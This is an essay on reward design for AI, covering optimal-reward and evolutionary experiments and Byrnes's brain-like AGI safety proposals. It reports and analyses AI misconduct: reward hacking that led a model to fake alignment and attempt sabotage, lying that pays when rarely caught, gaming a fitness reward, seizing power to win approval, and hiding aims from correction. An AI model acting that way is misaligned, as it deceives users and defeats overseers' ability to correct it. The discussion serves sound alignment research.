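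It may seem odd that an agent gains more fitness when its reward is something other than fitness. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, trace the advantage to the agent's limits. They used a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. The reward was:

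reward = (food weight × eating) + (novelty weight × novelty)

Eating counted as 1 when the agent had just eaten a worm and 0 otherwise. The novelty of an action in a given place was 1 − 1/c, where c was the number of steps since the agent had last taken that action there. Novelty was therefore 0 if the agent had done so one step ago and 0.9 if it had done so ten steps ago.

The agent could see the worm, but the researchers limited how many steps ahead it could plan. Eight steps were always enough, so an agent that could plan at least that far did best with a reward for worms alone. An agent that didn't plan at all moved at random whatever the reward was. Between these extremes, a reward for novelty helped a great deal, because it made an agent that couldn't plan far enough to reach the worm search the corridors systematically. In some cases it helped as much as planning two steps further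 ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without any limits would never benefit from a separate reward.

An agent that plans well can still be limited in what it perceives. In a second version of the experiment, the agent couldn't see the worm until reaching it and couldn't remember which corridors it had already checked. When rewarded only for eating worms, it ate about 1 in 10,000 steps, because it kept expecting food where it had found food before. An agent that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function weighted food at 0.147 and novelty at 0.989, and the agent using it ate about 409.

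In a third environment, the agent needed a different reward because its sensors couldn't distinguish the two squares of a dark room on the shortest route to the food. When rewarded only for worms, it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side. The best reward function penalised it for being in places where its predictions had been poor. The agent then took the long way round and ate about 6.5 times as much. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, likens this penalty to anxiety.

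Sorg also showed that the best reward function depends on how long the agent lives. His agents could eat worms, or carry a worm to a pond and exchange it for a fish. His measure of success, which was the same for all lifespans, counted each worm as 0.04 and each fish as 1. Agents took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For lives of up to 25,000 steps, the best reward function led agents to eat almost nothing but worms, and for lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best one led them to fish.

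If human rewards evolved this way, they suit learners with human memory, foresight and length of childhood. Copying those rewards into an AI with different limits could therefore work badly.

### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

In these experiments, researchers scored every reward function and picked the best. Natural selection works without anyone scoring or picking. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) simulated a population in which reward functions spread only if the agents that had them reproduced.

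Their agents moved around a flat world and ate food, which gave them energy. Staying alive used energy, and so did movement. An agent with little energy was more likely to die, as was an old one, and an agent with plenty was more likely to have a child. Children received some of their parent's energy and a slightly mutated copy of its reward function, but nothing it had learned. The reward function had two inherited weights:

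reward = (food weight × food eaten) + 0.01 × (movement weight × force of movement)

Both weights started near 0. After 300 to 400 generations, nearly all agents had a positive food weight, usually above 4. The movement weight became slightly negative, which resembles fatigue, in three of the five runs and strongly positive in the other two.

The positive weights are surprising because, by the simulation's own figures for energy, a reward function that simply tracked the agent's energy would have a movement weight of −0.008 for a food weight of 4. Agents in two of the runs instead got reward for wasting energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this helps the young, since a newborn that has never found food has no other reason to move, although it can make experienced agents less efficient. They haven't tested this explanation, which resembles the optimal reward experiments, where a reward for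 activity made up for what the learner did not yet know.

The environment affected how strongly selection acted. When food was dense, agents lived long whatever their rewards, the food weight rarely became large, and the movement weight showed no clear tendency. When the food kept moving between corners of the world, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs. In worlds that also had poor or poisonous food, the weights for these foods were less stable than the weight for normal food.

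Natural selection may leave reward functions varied because many work almost equally well, so mutations persist, especially where life is easy. Different reward functions may also do best in different places, periods or social roles, which would stop any one from replacing the rest.

### Automated search for rewards and for learning rules

Engineers also want to find good reward functions automatically. As *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2018) points out, trying every candidate doesn't scale to larger problems. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) instead evolved small computer programs that calculated the reward. These programs outperformed the best of the 3,240 reward functions in the world of food and water, because evolution wasn't confined to a fixed list of values. Adding irrelevant inputs slowed the search only a little. In *Reward Design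 via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) adjusted the reward function in small steps while the agent was still learning, which natural selection can't do within an individual's lifetime.

Language models can now also write reward functions. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write rewards for simulated robots as code, trained the robots, and gave GPT-4 the results so it could improve the code. On 83% of 29 tasks, the robots did better with these rewards than with rewards written by human experts.

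Searching for a learning rule, which sets how a learner's estimates change after each reward, is different from searching for a reward function. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) kept the games' own rewards and searched for a better learning rule, using the pooled experience of many agents in many environments. The rule they found outperformed rules designed by people on a standard set of Atari games and did well on several tests that were not used in the search.

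Only the search for rewards changes what an agent is trying to get, but both kinds of search can affect what it ends up caring about. In people, selection has presumably acted on both at once.

### Is evolution a good analogy for AI training?

Some AI safety researchers see human evolution as a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that selection favoured genes only for their success at being passed on, yet people don't aim to pass on their genes. They enjoy ice cream and music, and many use contraception. He concludes that even thorough training on an exact measure of success doesn't make an AI system care about that measure. The difference might become visible only when the system has options it lacked in training.

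The human case shows that a process can select minds by one standard and produce minds that care about other things, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens. It also doesn't show that selection failed, because even a perfect designer would give a limited learner aims that differ from the designer's own. In the experiment with the unseen worms, researchers who cared only about worms eaten found that the best agent got far more reward for novelty.

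The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, make the same point about people. If our ancestors had fully understood how the world works, selection would have favoured a simple desire for as many descendants as possible. Since they didn't, it was better for them to want food and sex.

This suggests a more specific danger than Yudkowsky's general one. Rewards that suit a limited learner may stop suiting it when its abilities or options grow. If the agent with a novelty weight of 0.989 became able to see the worms, it could still get up to 0.989 for an action it hadn't taken lately but only 0.147 for a meal. Contraception is a similar case. People came to understand reproduction well enough to separate it from sex, but sex remained as rewarding as before.

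*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) adds a reason to be careful about saying that evolution "trained" people. Gradient training uses an objective to work out which changes would improve a network. Selection only filters random variations, and an organism passes if it survives long enough to reproduce. By this account, evolution never aimed people at fitness the way a developer aims a network at low error.

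Pope goes further in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), arguing against using evolution to predict that AI systems will suddenly outgrow their good behaviour. Selection could change only genomes, while each person's values came from a separate learning process with vastly more steps. Each lifetime gives selection one result, the number of surviving offspring. A learner that got some reward every waking minute would receive about 350,000 signals in a year. AI training changes the network itself with each example, so it is much more like learning within a lifetime than like selection.

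On this view, children came to like ice cream because its taste triggered reward, so people ended up wanting what their rewards had reinforced. They were never trained to want fitness. Modern people learned their values from the beginning in a world with ice cream, rather than learning them on the savannah and carrying them into a new environment. Selection could hardly have rewarded the thought of genetic fitness, because no one had the concept until recently and, if Turner is right, genes can't locate learned concepts.

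Pope's argument shows that the gap between fitness and human wants is poor evidence about the gap between an AI system's reward and its aims, but not that the second gap is small. The agents in the coin game got reward directly for reaching the coin and still learned to run to the right. People don't simply value reward either. de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, describes someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less, although no new reward has taught them this. He proposes that innate reward signals are evidence the brain uses to estimate what is valuable, rather than what people want. If so, even a learner with well-chosen rewards may reason its way to aims that those rewards never reinforced.

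Which comparison fits better also depends on how developers work. Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that evolution would be a good model if developers found a learning algorithm by blind search, but that they were more likely to write it themselves. Developers now use automated search for some of this work. A team that tries many reward functions, tests the resulting systems and keeps the reward function that scored best is doing roughly what natural selection did. The systems never learned from the test score, so a good score is weak evidence that they care about what the test was meant to measure. When the team trains one of those systems on people's judgements of its answers, the closer comparison is a child learning from reward, and the relevant evidence is how children come to care about more than praise.

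## What this means for specifying values in AI

If children come to care about more than praise because of the rewards they are born with, AI developers could try to build similar rewards into their systems. Steven Byrnes has worked on this proposal for years and has found many ways it could fail. Shard theorists are more hopeful that an imperfect reward can produce good values. Miller wants designers to account for how much people's values differ.

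### Drives or goals

Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (revised January 2026) describes two ways to design a brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could invent technologies or carry out complex projects. In the "controlled AGI" approach, developers decide what the system should try to do, such as design a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe. They then steer its learned motives towards that goal through the reward function or interpretability tools, which help researchers read what a network represents.

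In the "social-instinct AGI" approach, developers work out which innate drives lead people to care about one another, build edited versions of those drives into the system, and let its values develop. The developers wouldn't know exactly which values the system would end up with, so their confidence would have to come from understanding how those values develop.

Byrnes recommends research on both, because nobody knows whether either is feasible, and because developers could combine them. But in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he is much more pessimistic about direct steering. He doesn't know how to make a learner want something as complicated as what people would choose if they knew more. He has ideas for making it want something simple or easily measured, but a powerful system that pursued only that could be dangerous. Suppose such a system wants people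 to be pleased with its answers. It will tell them whatever sounds convincing if it cares about their immediate reaction, and it has a reason to seize power and brainwash them if it cares about their reaction in the long run.

The alternative begins with two drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about you, so you want your friends to like and admire you. Even imagining a friend's admiration brings a little of this reward, and Byrnes thinks pride comes from this. People also enjoy picking fights with their enemies and seeing them suffer. Byrnes believes developers could leave these hostile drives out of an AI, though he expects side effects, and other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

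A system with sympathy alone might put everyone on a heroin drip, because its only goal would be for people to feel pleasure. Approval Reward could restrain it by making it proud of being honest and respecting what people want.

One of Byrnes's worries is whom the system would care about. He thinks people have innate detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch, and that sympathy begins with whatever triggers them and extends from there. Similar detectors in a machine might miss some people, or respond to teddy bears and lead the machine to spend resources on the toys' welfare.

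Byrnes has also wavered on whether pride would survive a great difference in power. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. A system far more intelligent than people might know that nobody could catch it, so imagining this would have less effect. But some people try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, who can't catch them in the ordinary way. Byrnes also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power for 30 years and who Byrnes thinks stayed fairly humble. Lee's example is weak evidence because he is only one ruler and his power was never absolute.

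The copy would also be incomplete. Byrnes suggests that researchers might realistically understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour. That may not be enough, since fraternal twins share many genes but can still differ greatly in traits that depend on combinations of genes.

### Rewards for thoughts

Most reward functions in machine learning depend only on what a system does and what happens in the world. Byrnes calls them "behaviorist", and argues in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that they can't punish lying, only getting caught. Suppose that a lie gains a system 1 unit of reward and costs it 10 if somebody notices:

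average reward for lying = 1 − (10 × chance of getting caught)

If people catch one lie in five, the average reward for lying is −1, and the system learns to be honest. If it gets so good at lying that people catch only one lie in twenty, the average is +0.5, and it learns to lie. If the system also receives a penalty of 2 whenever it thinks of deceiving someone and then does it, lying averages −1.5 when people catch one lie in twenty, and −1 even when they catch none.

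Byrnes thinks human social drives depend on thoughts in this way. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a button that would secretly destroy a planet of happy aliens and get his wife a bubble tea. He wouldn't press it, because the thought of the aliens suffering would be unpleasant in itself, even though he could never meet them and nobody would find out.

A predictor that kept learning while a friend was away would unlearn its response to her distress, because each thought of her would arrive without any sight or sound of her to confirm it. If the response started at a strength of 0.8 and the learning rate were 0.25, ten such thoughts would reduce it to 0.8 × 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.05. People would then stop caring about anyone out of sight. To prevent this, Byrnes proposes that the predictor learns only when innate circuits detect that a person is present. At other times its learning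 rate is zero, but it still responds to thoughts.

Developers could easily copy this rule if they could reliably detect deceptive thoughts. With an unreliable detector, they would punish some innocent thoughts and miss some deceptive ones. Training might then favour the kinds of deception the detector missed, which would again reward the system for not getting caught, this time for its thoughts.

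### The reply to Silver and Sutton

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, predicted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI agents will learn mainly from their own experience. They proposed a reward function that adapts to its user. For someone who wants to get fit, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, then gradually correct the combination based on how satisfied the user reports being.

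Byrnes (2025) replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that all such combinations reward terrible things, so choosing cleverly among them wouldn't help. An agent could raise its score by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. It could also force the user to report satisfaction, so the corrections wouldn't fix this.

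These examples show what would earn an agent the most reward, which may not be what it would come to want. Byrnes's cocaine example shows that a learner can reject something it expects to be rewarding, so an agent that had learned to care about its user's health might refuse to cheat with the step counter. Byrnes accepts that errors in the reward could cancel out errors in what the agent learns from it, but he thinks this is unlikely, and Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect it. Byrnes's reply shows that Silver and Sutton's plan offers no assurance of safety. It is less convincing as proof that the resulting agents would be callous, because that depends on what they learn as well as on what would score highest.

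Developers can already correct many failures by switching an agent off, changing its reward or environment, and training it again. Byrnes expects this to stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and hide its aims. Before then, developers might notice a few clumsy attempts at deception, train them away, and wrongly conclude they had solved the problem.

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. Yet changing the sign of the reward turns a program that learns to win a board game into one that learns to lose it. Researchers working on the optimal reward problem do study the choice of reward, but they look for the one that makes a learner most successful, whereas Byrnes wants to know which reward would make it care about people.

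### What shard theorists and Miller would advise

Shard theorists see human beings as evidence that a fairly simple reward can lead to care for others. No innate circuit detects a famine on another continent, yet some people give money to its victims. If such concern can develop from rewards for smiles and company, a reward function doesn't have to describe everything its designers want the learner to value.

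They therefore advise designers to think about what each reward will teach. In *Four usages of "loss" in AI*, Alex Turner objects to calling a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) "aligned". He would rather designers state how they want a system to think and act, then explain why a particular loss function should produce that thinking. A team that wanted an honest assistant would have to explain why its training would strengthen honesty rather than a habit of sounding honest.

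This is good advice, but the human example only partly supports it. The example shows that at least one kind of reward function, in one kind of learner, often leads to concern for others. It doesn't show that the reward function is simple, and Byrnes's estimate of thousands of lines of pseudocode suggests it isn't. The result isn't reliable even among people, since some grow up callous. An AI system would also differ from any person in its body, upbringing and learning speed.

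Miller advises AI designers to model the variety of human values and their genetic structure. Designers who ignore this variety might build a system for an average person who doesn't exist. For example, if half the members of a community want strict religious schools and half want secular ones, a system based only on the average preference might offer mildly religious schools that neither group wants.

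The genetic structure seems less useful. A system can ask people what they want, or observe what they choose, without knowing how much of the variation between them is associated with genetic differences. Genetic evidence might help it predict which preferences will last, but heritability can change when people's options do, as the example of the closed library shows.

A good model of human values also wouldn't make a system care about them. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer without social drives would learn what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but wouldn't want Ahmed to get any, and would want to join the queue only if they already liked ice cream. A con artist also needs to understand people's values to deceive them. Miller's proposal could therefore improve a system that already cared about people, but designers would need another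 way to make it care.

### A genome, a parent and a developer

The three views draw on what genes and parents do for children. Developers are in a different position from both:

| | Genome | Parent | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the reward function? | Largely, by building the innate reward circuits | No. The child's own reward function evaluates praise and punishment | Yes, though a reward model learned from human judgements may contain errors |
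| Sees inside the learner? | Only through circuits that respond to certain signals in the brain | No. A parent has to judge from words and behaviour | Partly, with interpretability tools |
| Controls the environment? | No. Genes rely on what children normally encounter | Partly, and mostly in childhood | Largely during training, much less after release |
| Can rerun the process? | Not for one person, though selection tests variants over generations | No. A second child has different genes and a different childhood | Yes, at a cost, as long as the system doesn't hide its faults |

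Parents' limited influence on their children's values need not discourage AI developers, who, unlike parents, choose the reward function. But it suggests that a kind upbringing would not be enough to give an AI good values. Byrnes points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, and that someone has sometimes lost a limb as a result.

In Byrnes's view, developers most resemble parents after a system is released. If the system keeps learning, its reward function will keep selecting among new options, as a grown child's does. As a first approximation, he would therefore ignore the system's "childhood". But he adds that an AI system might take irreversible actions before it had time to change, or edit its own code to make its early desires permanent. Either would give its early training more lasting influence than most parents have.

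A human-style childhood would also be slow. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system might run 1,000 times faster than a brain, in which case 20 years of experience would take about a week. If it also needed 5,000 hours of conversation with a person, that would add another 30 weeks unless several copies could talk at once. Developers who skipped the conversations would have a large advantage. Byrnes suggests that the system might instead learn mostly from videos, which can play at high speed. Developers could also choose whom it admires, which gives them more control than parents have over a teenager.

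### How much applies to language models

Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that learn from reward from the start. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes the obvious objection that people and language models can both behave better than the ruthless agents he fears.

He answers that language models become decent in a different way. In pretraining, a model that learns to predict the next word also learns to produce it. A child can't learn to speak this directly, because hearing a word and moving the mouth to say it involve different signals in the brain. Children also copy mainly the people they admire, whereas a pretrained model needs no such motive. It can learn kindness from human writing without any reward for kindness.

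The findings from twins and adoption therefore apply poorly to this stage, because a model has no innate reward that selects what it learns from its data. In Byrnes's account, a language model's upbringing should matter far more than a child's does. Consistent with this, Itzhak and colleagues found that pretraining influenced a model's biases more than later fine-tuning did.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, and people disagree about how much it changes. Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that language models get almost all their abilities from imitation, and in July 2026 he published a post titled *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. One reader objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training. In the discussion of *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, another commenter argued that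 pretraining gives a model many possible ways to behave, and reinforcement learning then selects among them and is mostly responsible for making the model well behaved. If so, reward design matters for language models too. The commenter added that researchers mostly examine the few rewards already in use and seldom try alternatives.

An experiment at Anthropic shows that rewards can affect much more than the behaviour they strengthen. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it for passing the tests in real training tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its developers' aims and attempt sabotage, none of which the tasks required. Ordinary safety training made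 it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working on tasks as an agent.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but didn't develop the wider misconduct. The tests rewarded the same cheating in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that people in human writing who knowingly cheat often do other bad things, while people who bend the rules with permission don't. The model would then have learned to connect cheating with other misconduct during pretraining, and the reward would have activated that connection. This supports the commenter's picture of selection, and it means developers can't judge a reward without considering what the model has already learned.

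Byrnes doubts that imitation will keep future systems safe. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and asking them to invent new sciences. He thinks they would have to decide which new ideas to keep by whether the ideas worked, and that the influence of human writing would fade over the centuries. A reader replied that systems which begin by imitating people might keep humanlike goals as they became more capable. Neither prediction follows from the evidence on existing models, because both depend on how much of what a system learned by imitation later learning would replace.

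### Separating reward, environment and chance

Researchers can assign reward functions at random to artificial learners, which they can't do with children. The most direct experiment would be to vary the reward function, the environment and the random seed independently, then measure how much of the variation in learned values is associated with each.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that small agents gather food in a simulated world. One reward function counts only food, and the other adds some reward when a hungry companion gets to eat. In one environment companions return favours, and in the other they never do. Researchers train 100 agents with different seeds in each of the four combinations. They then switch learning off, introduce unfamiliar companions, and record how often each agent gives up food to help. The averages are:

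| Reward function | Companions return favours | Companions never do | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Food and a companion's relief | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Average | 50% | 30% | 40% |

Average scores with the two reward functions are 25 points above and below the overall average of 40%, which gives a variance of 25² = 625. Average scores in the two environments are 10 points above and below it, which gives 10² = 100. If these effects simply added, agents with the second reward function and helpful companions would score 40 + 25 + 10 = 75%. They score 80%, and each of the other combinations also differs from its expected score by 5 points, so the interaction between reward and environment contributes 5² = 25. Finally, suppose the seed adds a variance of 250 within each combination.

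The total variance is 1,000. The reward function accounts for 62.5% of it, the environment for 10%, their interaction for 2.5% and the seed for 25%. Agents that share a reward function and an environment would correlate at 0.75, like identical twins raised together. Agents that share only a reward function would correlate at 0.625, like identical twins raised apart, and agents that share only an environment would correlate at 0.10, like adoptive siblings.

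Given this result, developers who wanted helpful agents should work on the reward function first. If the environment had accounted for most of the variance, they should put more effort into choosing training situations, and keep checking an agent's values after release if it went on learning. If the random seed had accounted for most of it, no choice of reward or environment would reliably produce helpful agents. Developers would have to train many agents, test each one thoroughly and discard most of them, and they might still keep one that did well on the test without having the values they wanted.

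A large interaction between reward function and environment would be the easiest result to misread. Suppose one reward function produced 80% helpfulness in the first environment and 20% in the second, and another produced the reverse. Each reward function and each environment would average 50%, so someone who studied them separately would conclude that neither mattered. Developers would then need to test whole combinations of reward function and environment, and a reward function copied from humans might work only in an environment like a human childhood.

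As with heritability, the shares of variance would depend on what the researchers chose to vary. The averages would also matter. If every agent helped only 2% of the time, there would be hardly any variance to divide, and the researchers should try something completely different.

A longer version could test how accurate a copy of human drives has to be. Researchers would take a reward function that reliably produced helpful agents, alter it a little at a time, and plot how quickly helpfulness declined. A gradual decline would support Byrnes's hope that a partial copy is enough, while a sudden one would count against it.

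For language models, the environment would include the pretraining text. Chang and colleagues have separated the effects of data and seeds on refusals of harmful requests. A fuller study would also give models from each pretraining run several different rewards. Such experiments would have to use small models, because repeated pretraining is expensive. They therefore couldn't test Byrnes's main fear, that a model could foresee correction by its developers and hide its goals, because small models can't do this.
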